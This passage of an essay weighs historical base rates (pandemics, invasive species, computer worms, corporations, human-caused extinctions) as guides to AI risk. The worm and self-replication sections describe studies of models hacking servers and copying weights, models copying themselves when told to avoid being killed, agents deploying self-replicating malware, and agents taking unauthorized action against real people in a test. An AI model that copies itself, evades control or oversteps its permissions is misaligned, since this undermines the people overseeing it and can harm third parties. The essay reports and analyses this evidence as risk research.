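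The 1918 pandemic caused about three quarters of these deaths, so the average of the other four would have been a very poor guide to its toll. *Pandemic risk* describes severity by return time, as insurers do. If there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as a given level, that level has a return time of 100 years. The paper uses 1918 as its severe case, but a century is a short record for events this rare. Centuries earlier, the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in about five years.

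Even the Black Death came nowhere near killing everyone. As people die or become immune, the survivors meet fewer infectious people, and isolated groups may never meet any. This protection is weaker if the germ can also live in another species.

### Introduced species

Ecologists have a base rate for species that people bring to a new place. Under Mark Williamson's "tens rule", which is based on figures from Britain, about one in ten of these species establishes a lasting population, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or 1% overall. But *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports that insects and other organisms released to control weeds established themselves 61% of the time, partly because people released them in large numbers.

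*Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that the ecologists Jeschke and Pyšek found no empirical support for the rule and proposed a rate of 25% for plants and invertebrates. If 25% is right for both stages, about 6% of introductions produce a pest, six times the original figure.

The rate also depends on how long one waits. In *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, Schmidt and Drake (2011) examined 7,866 ornamental plants that people had grown in Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3% had spread into the wild, and the state listed 0.5% as noxious. But among the 815 species that had arrived more than 80 years earlier, 31% had spread and 3% were listed as noxious, while 2.4% of the more recent arrivals had spread. Many of the recent arrivals probably hadn't had enough time to spread, so counting them as failures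 makes plants look safer than they are.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because failed introductions usually go unnoticed, as *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out. If, for every hundred species on record, another hundred arrived by accident and died unseen, the true rate would be half the recorded one.

Most introduced species still do little harm after these corrections. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* counts 2,739 invasive species among 26,242 alien plants in Australia, and ecologists predict that another 5,907 will become weeds. Even if they all do, about two thirds will remain harmless. Yet a very small release is sometimes enough to establish a population. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* describes a beetle population that began with a single pregnant female and lasted at least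 five years.

The chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, shows how bad the exceptions can be. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that the fungus has contributed to the decline of at least 500 species, including 90 that went extinct. Scientists have described about 8,400 amphibian species. Researchers found the fungus in 1,375 of the 2,525 species they sampled. After nearly wiping out one species, it can survive in others that tolerate it, so it doesn't run out of hosts as a germ that infects only humans might.

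The count is uncertain because some frogs vanished before anyone tested them. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the threatened or extinct species that conservationists had listed as at risk from it. The damage also varies greatly between lineages of the fungus. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* attributes the die-offs to one lineage and describes others as less virulent.

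The fungus shows that self-copying things don't always stop spreading before they exterminate their victims. But frogs can't isolate the sick or develop a treatment, so their fate is a poor guide to what would happen to a species that can.

### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines again and again until they were too slow to use. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and sent out fixes within days. Some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, which delayed the fixes.

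The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected at least 75,000. The table applies the logistic equation to these figures, starting from one infected machine.

| Time after release | Copies with no limit | Copies if K is 75,000 |
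|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |

During the first minute, a count of the copies would not have shown whether there was a limit. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how the real worm followed this kind of curve until it began to clog the networks it was using. The worm still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Many administrators were blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had already infected almost every vulnerable machine.

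Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, who later helped study Slammer, warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that attackers could rapidly take over vast numbers of computers, and they predicted much faster worms on theoretical grounds. Slammer confirmed their prediction about speed within months. It led to canceled flights and broken cash machines, but an expert told IT World Canada that it was easy to remove. Administrators had to restart the server and then patch it or close the channel the worm used.

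Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and was much harder to remove. A group of companies and researchers instead blocked the web addresses where infected machines were programmed to collect instructions. Many machines stayed infected for years, but Conficker's makers never used them for a major attack.

The costliest worms came in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used powerful tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost to hackers.

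None of these worms did lasting damage to civilization, partly because each was a fixed program that relied on one or a few weaknesses. Once defenders understood those weaknesses, the same fix worked everywhere. Owners could also wipe a machine and start again. Halstead and Righetti write that individual hackers regularly launched large worm attacks from 1998 to 2005, but better security has since made this much harder.

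Restraint and luck also limited the damage. Slammer was not designed to destroy anything, and Moore and colleagues thought a malicious version would have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from worst-case versions of the 2017 worms at around $100 billion, a terrible loss but only about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

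### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a set of evaluations called *RepliBench* (2025) to detect early whether a model can copy itself. *RepliBench* divides this ability into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, running them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of the new machines. It tests these separately, in 20 families of tasks. A model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

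The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. AISI gave models ten attempts and counted a success if any attempt worked, so a model that succeeded on only 7% of attempts would have scored above 50%. An escaped AI could perhaps retry a failed step, but each failure might also expose it.

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions and had no evidence that any had tried to do so unprompted.

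In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process of self-copying by instructing models to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
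| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These figures leave out runs where the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. The models in the table had no access to their own weights and copied an open model's weights instead. But a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one experiment it spread through three more computers on different continents in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

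The servers were deliberately easy targets, each with a single weakness and no defenses. The reproduction number, meaning the average number of new copies each copy makes, depends on how many such servers a copy finds as well as on the 33% success rate. If each copy found four, it would make 1.3 new copies on average, enough to spread. If each found two, it would make 0.67, and the line would die out. The experiment shows that models can carry out the steps, but not how many such targets they would find on the internet.

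In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models tested by Anthropic could already do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match them by the end of the year if progress continued.

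*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious. It reviewed two 2025 studies that point in opposite directions and found that neither showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles. It counts one of them, RepliBench, as evidence against self-replication. In the other direction, Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". The review is right that nobody has shown replication in realistic conditions, but evidence from 2025 is a poor guide to models that are a year newer.

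Whether models would copy themselves without being told to is a separate question. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that in an Anthropic experiment, three Claude agents with conflicting instructions about the same software used self-replicating programs against one another. Those programs copied themselves, not Claude, but the agents chose self-copying as a means to another goal, which is the kind of intermediate goal pessimists worry about.

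In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI controlled the systems the agents ran on, an advantage it would lose if copies were running elsewhere.

### Which limits would hold for AI

Size is the clearest difference between AI and older worms. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending the model over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 72 minutes, while sending Slammer would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The copy then needs a machine that can run it, and Air and colleagues used a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*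 thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not currently spread because it needs so many resources.

In the logistic equation, large files lower the growth rate, r, and scarce chips lower the carrying capacity, K. A small model partly escapes both limits. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, describes a test that ran a small model across 15 smart TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each. But a model that can run on such devices is much less capable than the systems pessimists fear most. How long that remains true depends on how fast small models improve.

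Some AI agents have even less to copy. *Personality self-replicators* points out that a few text files, about 50 KB in total, can define an agent's character and instructions. These files would spread easily, but they do nothing without a model to run them. A company that runs the model can cut off every copy it finds, but nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

Zhou and Freeman also expect a small AI worm to spread slowly, taking days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would need about seven weeks to become 75,000. That would give people time to respond if they noticed it. Slammer was obvious because it jammed networks. Moore and colleagues warned that if it had stopped after 10 minutes, people might have taken days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

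The record of older worms is least useful where AI can adapt. Germs adapt through random mutation and selection. Slammer could not adapt at all, so its K was the number of machines with one particular flaw. In June 2026 researchers described a prototype AI worm that does not depend on a single weakness (Mogensen 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). It took about five days to infect half of an isolated test network, according to Gizmodo. For such a worm, K includes every machine that has any flaw it can find and enough power to run it, and no single patch would stop it. Even small models can cope with unfamiliar devices to some extent. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters set up a running AI model on eight of nine types of hardware.

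Defenders will also use AI, which can help them find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Halstead and Righetti surveyed about 20 experts and forecasters on a policy of giving trusted defenders a new model four months before its general release. The typical respondent expected this to reduce the risk from worms, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Repairs help only if manufacturers publish them and people install them. Slammer spread even though Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and the makers of cheap TV boxes may never publish one.

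AI copies would still depend on electricity, networks and machines that people maintain. If the copies killed everyone while that was true, they would soon stop running. This dependence gives people a way to fight back, but using it can disrupt services people need. Administrators could block the Slammer worm without much disruption because it used a channel that carried little other traffic. Moore and colleagues noted that if it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did.

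For forecasters, the biological lesson that best applies to AI is that most escapes fail, but the chance that at least one spreads widely grows with the number of escapes. If each escape had a 1% chance of spreading widely, then, as with the 100 inventions, at least one of 100 independent escapes would more likely than not do so. The 1% is only an illustration, since even the figures for plants in Hawaii vary several-fold depending on how long ago the plants arrived. A few failed escapes should not reassure anyone, and the recovery from Slammer is weak evidence about a worm that can change its methods.

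But something can spread widely without causing a catastrophe. The Slammer worm infected nearly every machine it could and then did little except scan for more. If AI copies spread as widely, the danger would depend on what they could do together and whether people could outwit them.

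## Have there been agents more capable than any human before?

No one can build an airliner or win a war alone, but companies and states regularly do such things. Some writers conclude that people have lived with superhuman agents for centuries. If they are right, a superhuman AI would not be the first superhuman agent, and the record of companies and states would be a guide to it. Many pessimists instead cite the spread of humans around the world as the precedent, which most large animals on several continents did not survive.

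### Companies and states as agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can be an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs and goals, and acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. A company can do this, and its views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors of the commuter's railway agree that it should build a new line only if passengers want it and the railway can afford it.

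| Director | Do passengers want it? | Can the railway afford it? | Should the railway build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for building has majority support, yet most directors vote against building. To have a consistent policy, the railway must overrule a majority on something. The directors could, for instance, vote only on the two reasons and then build the line, although two of the three think this is a mistake. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid this problem if it works for any combination of opinions and treats all members and all questions alike.

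The political theorist David Runciman compares such groups with AI in *The Handover* (2023). People created states and companies to do what individuals could not, handed them many decisions, and now depend on them. Runciman takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) likewise describes corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. Kuipers thinks the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world is very small.

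Two science fiction writers made a darker version of this comparison in December 2017. Charles Stross, in a talk called "Dude, You Broke the Future!", described companies as slow AI, money-making machines with people as parts. Ted Chiang argued in an essay that technology executives who fear an AI pursuing one goal at any cost are describing their own companies. *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), an online discussion of the essay, quotes Chiang as writing that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". The executives' fear may come from their own industry, but they could still be right about AI.

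*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also classes AI with large institutions, but denies that either is an agent. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price, and a bureaucracy condenses a population into categories. A large model condenses a vast amount of human writing and lets people rearrange it. Farrell and colleagues think people treat all these systems as agents because agents are easier to think about. A 2026 follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to regard large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

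This is more convincing for markets, which have no goal, than for companies, which have directors who set one. It has also become less convincing for AI. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were very far from being able to act on a changing world and design new goals. By late 2026, AI systems could work through tasks that take a person a week, choosing their own intermediate goals. A model alone may still be more like a library than an employee, but developers now build agents from models.

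### One company and one state

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 so that a group of London merchants could trade in Asia. In 1765, after its troops defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, the Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, which killed between one and ten million people. By the early 1800s its army had about 200,000 men.

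Nobody in Bengal managed to stop the Company, but Parliament could, because the Company needed its charter renewed and, in the early 1770s, a large loan to avoid bankruptcy. Parliament imposed conditions in 1773, put the Company's policy in India under government supervision in 1784, ended its trade in 1833, and transferred its territory to the Crown in 1858 after a rebellion. This took 85 years, and Indians were still under foreign rule afterward.

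No parliament could overrule the Soviet state, and no court or election could restrain Stalin. The state's grain seizures contributed to a famine in the early 1930s that killed at least 5 million people, and its secret police executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938. By 1986 the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads. It collapsed five years later, partly because people stopped obeying it. When hardline officials tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days.

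Optimists can fairly point out that humanity has survived both of these, and every other company and state. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths, but adds that they have been a great force for good. People also learned to limit the damage by building institutions. Farrell and colleagues list some of these, from libel law for printers to deposit insurance for banks, and note that they worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and took sustained effort to create.

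But companies have been safe partly because governments supervise them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that governments would not let a large company keep its own nuclear weapons, and that some companies might if they could. The fact that no company has destroyed a country is therefore weak evidence about what companies would do unsupervised, just as the lack of robberies at Fort Knox is weak evidence about what thieves would do if the vault were unguarded. States are a harder test because most answer to no higher authority. But hardly any state could have killed everyone even if its leaders had wanted to. The exceptions date from the nuclear age, so the relevant record covers nine current nuclear powers and about eighty years.

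Parliament could restrain the Company because Britain was stronger. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether people can control groups only by limiting how well the groups think, or whether some controls keep working as a group becomes more intelligent. The history of companies is encouraging for AI only if such controls exist or if the people restraining an AI have something at least as capable on their side.

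### How a company differs from a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The definitions in the table follow *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, and the comparison with companies follows *Are corporations superintelligent*.

| Kind | What it could do | How companies compare |
|---|---|---|
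| Speed | What a human does, but much faster | No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute |
| Collective | Excel by combining many smaller minds, especially on work that divides into parts | Strong: a company can design every part of a smartphone |
| Quality | Intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice | Weak: ten thousand average physicists are a poor substitute for one who could invent general relativity |

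*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, presents Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would have lost to the world champion, even after finding its best player and perhaps improving that person's play a little. According to the page, corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

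The best test of this is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and a team called the World. Anyone could vote on the World's next move, and each side had 24 hours per move. Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* reports that about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part. Four young experts advised the team, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best ideas from the public forum and from stronger players into a shared tree of moves and replies. The World played the move she recommended every time from move 10 to move 50. Kasparov said the game turned decisively in his favor only after move 51, and the World resigned after move 62.

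Arbital cites Kasparov's victory as evidence that large groups gain little on such tasks, while Nielsen cites the closeness of the game as evidence that they gain a lot. A reader of Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush. Under the standard chess formula,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

so Krush alone would have scored between 9% and 15% against him. The loss itself is weak evidence. If the World had been Kasparov's equal, and half of such games ended in draws, it would still have lost a quarter of the time. If it had been only as strong as Krush, it would have lost about 70–90% of the time, which makes the loss roughly three times as likely. The quality of the game points the other way, since Krush alone would probably not have kept Kasparov in doubt for fifty moves.

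Other readers doubted that the crowd contributed much. They credited Krush, a few grandmasters, and the slow pace, which removed Kasparov's advantage in rapid calculation. Kasparov could also read most of the World's discussions. Whichever explanation is right, 50,000 people with a day for each move did not outplay the best individual.

Companies and states also consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak plans or leave. Arbital describes a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would use humans as raw material. Even a tobacco company's staff would balk at that plan, because it would kill them too. Executives also personally risk prison or disgrace, so they may hold back even when a crime would profit the company.

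Suppose an organization's plan depends on 100 people staying silent, and each has a 1% chance of talking. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 63%. A hundred copies of one AI model, given the same information, might all make the same decision, in which case the chance could be close to 1%. People can't be counted on to refuse orders, since the Company's soldiers and Stalin's secret police mostly did as they were told. But human refusal has sometimes been the last defense, as in Moscow in 1991, and an organization staffed by AI systems would not automatically have that defense.

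Some people reject the contrast between AI and organizations. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's computers as part of it, so better software makes the organization more intelligent. According to the essay, Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that organizations are less versatile than human beings. The essay's definition also creates a problem for its conclusion, because if an organization's computers come to do nearly all of its thinking, its members lose their ability to slow it down or refuse.

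### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to check whether AI has the same limits as a company, because many of its problems are hard to divide among a thousand people and a proof is either valid or not.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. The conjecture, which Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. It says that even in the best arrangement, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. To refute it, the model had to find arrangements of ever more points in which the number of pairs grows markedly faster than Erdős conjectured.

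On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly prime numbers occur. The proof exists only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It is 17 million lines long, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers accepted it.

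A company could also produce something this long. One person writing 1,000 lines every working day would need about 68 years, but a thousand such people would need 17 working days. The ideas are stronger evidence of greater capability, because the world's number theorists are themselves a large collective and had worked on the problem for generations. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out one of Claude's suggestions as one that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

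So a human and an AI produced the proof together, just as human-computer teams once played the best chess. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Expert guidance therefore mattered for the hardest problem but not for many easier ones. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had also written a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI, but within hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems in it. If Masullo or someone else repairs it, the Riemann hypothesis will have been within the reach of one person.

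Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis result is better evidence than the earlier results. The famous problems AI solved before it might have been ones that happened to suit AI, but people had said for decades that solving the Riemann hypothesis would be a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything that developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

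Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. An AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR found that models do worse when their answers can't be checked automatically, which supports this view. After OpenAI announced in September that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). The comparison also supports Williams's doubts, since chess computers have beaten every human for years, but their skill has not carried over to fields such as politics.

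An AI trying to take control would have to outwit people who react to it, without a proof-checker to verify which plan would work. The results of 2026 provide little evidence about whether an AI could do this. But they show that AI is not bound by a limit that companies have, because on some single hard problems it has done what no group of experts had managed.

### The precedent of humans

Before humans spread around the world, most continents had many more large animals, such as mammoths, giant ground sloths and wombat relatives the size of a rhinoceros. The table gives rounded figures for mammals heavier than 44 kg, from a 2006 review by the paleontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky. They counted genera, or groups of closely related species. The dates for people refer to our species.

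| Region | Share of large-mammal genera lost | When people arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | about 20% | they evolved there |
| Northern Eurasia | about 35% | about 45,000 years ago |
| Australia | nearly 90% | at least 50,000 years ago |
| North America | about 70% | at least 15,000 years ago |
| South America | about 80% | at least 14,000 years ago |

Hunters could have done this without meaning to and without killing many animals at a time, because large animals breed slowly. If a population of a million can grow by at most 2% a year and hunters kill 4% a year, it shrinks by 2% a year and is down to its last animal after about 700 years. The decline would be too slow for any one generation of hunters to notice much.

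Researchers still dispute how much of the loss was due to climate. In North America many of the animals vanished as the last ice age ended, when temperatures and vegetation were changing quickly. In 2002 the archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer reviewed the evidence for hunting there and accepted only 14 sites. All 14 involved mammoths or mastodons, although dozens of kinds of animal had died out. In Australia the dates are so uncertain that some species may have died out before people arrived.

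But most of these animals had survived earlier ice ages and the warm periods between them. They also died out at different times in different places, after people arrived. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, long after those on the mainland had died out. The clearest case is New Zealand, where all nine species of moa, a group of giant flightless birds, disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival around 1300, with no great change in the climate. Climate probably made many populations more vulnerable, but the whole pattern is hard to explain without people.

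This dispute matters less to a forecaster than the choice of reference class. If climate alone caused half of the extinctions, a base rate of 50% would fall to 25%. As Freitas-Groff's estimates showed, the figure changes far more depending on whether we count humans as one species among eight great apes or among 450 primates.

Our closest relatives are a more worrying comparison, because they were intelligent too. About 100,000 years ago there were at least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia and the Denisovans farther east. By about 30,000 years ago, as far as anyone knows, only our species was left. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made complex tools and had lived through several ice ages, but they died out within several thousand years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe.

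Neanderthals and Denisovans did not disappear completely. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 1–2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in New Guinea and the Philippines have a few percent from Denisovans. So some of them had children with modern humans, and "replacement" covers a mixture of absorption, competition and perhaps violence. Neanderthal populations were also small, and a 2019 study by Krist Vaesen and colleagues found that inbreeding and bad luck might have been enough to cause their extinction even if modern humans had never arrived. Today's population of eight billion is much less vulnerable to those risks.

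### Does greater intelligence cause extinction?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that intelligence does not decide whether one species drives another to extinction. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause the loss of three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI currently does none of these to humans.

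The plants show that something can cause extinctions without being intelligent. They don't show that intelligence is harmless, since it has helped humans use all three routes more effectively. Still, the objection corrects a careless version of the precedent, in which the smarter species wins automatically. Our species existed for well over 200,000 years before most of the extinctions outside Africa. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that power matters more than intelligence, though intelligence enabled people to improve their tools.

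Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligent AI would want to preserve humanity because AI needs people to mine metals, build chips and run power stations, much as people need plants for oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would remove that need, and they expect each step toward one to give people a chance to intervene.

Horses are a useful test of this argument. People bred and depended on them for thousands of years, and the United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after farmers had bought tractors, about 3 million were left. Nobody hated horses, but people stopped keeping most of them once tractors replaced their work. The comparison helps Richards and colleagues in one way, because the change took decades and was easy to see. But unlike horses, people could respond to such a change if they were willing to slow down automation that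 was making them richer.

Africa also offers some support for optimists. Its large animals had lived alongside early humans for more than a million years, and they lost far fewer genera than those of Australia or the Americas. A common explanation is that they had time to become wary as human hunters gradually improved. If AI also improves gradually, people may adapt to each stage. But the African animals adapted through many generations of deaths, and AI has gone from failing school mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis within a few years.

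Anyone who cites mammoths or Neanderthals is using a base rate, so they can't also say that AI has no precedent, though they can still say that no earlier invention resembles it. Like an optimist who cites printing presses, they have to explain which cases belong in the class and why AI is more like those than like the East India Company. The Company always depended on people as clerks, soldiers and lenders, some of whom could hold it back, whereas humans never depended on mammoths. AI in late 2026 still needs miners, builders and power-station crews, so in this respect it is much closer to the Company, but no company could have acquired AI's ability in mathematics by hiring more people.

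## What would put a risk outside every historical class?

The East India Company, the mammoth and the printing press can all serve as precedents for AI because any event belongs to many classes at once. Suppose the commuter's train is late on 5% of all days, 8% of Mondays and 2% of days with a certain driver. Tomorrow is a Monday and that driver is working. If the driver has never worked on a Monday before, tomorrow belongs to a class with no past cases, and so would any other day if we described it with a few more details.

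Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In a 2007 paper, Alan Hájek argued that it affects every account of probability, including those that treat probability as degree of belief. On his view, a probability is always relative to some class or set of assumptions, and this doesn't settle which one to act on. So pessimists don't strengthen their case by showing that AI is unique in some respect, since everything is, nor do optimists by showing that AI and the printing press are both inventions. Novelty matters only if it affects the outcome, as snow affects trains and new seats do not.

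### Four tests

Yudkowsky offers one test in his reply to Kokotajlo. He says a forecast from a class is only an analogy if the new case differs more from the members than they differ from each other. The commuter's train journeys differ in weather, driver and crowding, but a hot-air balloon journey differs far more from all of them, so the 5% is a poor guide to it. This test is weak because a jumbled class will admit almost anything. A class that already contains insulin, the printing press and the hydrogen bomb easily has room for AI, but is also too varied to be much use.

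A swap test follows from the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He proved that anyone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable, meaning that swapping cases would not change the probabilities, must reason as if every case had the same unknown chance, which the record helps to estimate. He also considered cases of several types, where a record of one type can partly inform forecasts about another. The commuter might swap two trains but not a train and a bus, yet 200 days of train records still help predict bus delays if the same snow delays both. How much they help depends on what the commuter believes about that connection, so the test can reveal a disagreement but not settle it.

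In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher John Norton looks for facts that justify relying on a record. He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is safe, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. This suggests a conditions test for a record of safety, which means identifying what kept the harm low and checking whether it still holds. Critics answer that people sometimes draw sensible conclusions from a record without knowing the facts behind it. That fairly describes most people's confidence in technology, and it means they could not tell if those facts changed.

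Finally, a range test checks whether some relevant quantity is outside the range of past cases. A bridge that has carried a thousand trains of up to 400 tons may not carry one of 800 tons. But the test is useless until someone shows that the quantity matters, because a train could also be a brighter red than any before it, and its color wouldn't affect whether the bridge holds.

### Trains and the atmosphere

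Early railways failed the range test. By the 1840s trains ran faster than any horse could gallop, and some doctors feared that this would harm passengers' minds. But the body responds to changes in speed and hardly at all to speed itself, which is why nobody feels the Earth moving around the Sun at about 30 km per second. Whatever had protected the minds of coach passengers therefore still protected people on trains.

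Speed did matter to accidents, because doubling a train's speed quadruples the energy of a collision. The record of stagecoaches was therefore a poor guide to railway crashes. The range test alone could not have distinguished the real danger from the imaginary one.

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

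No base rate could help, because the bomb would be hotter than anything in the record. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released far more energy than any bomb, but at much lower temperatures. The physicists could instead work out what igniting the atmosphere would require. The reaction spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent.

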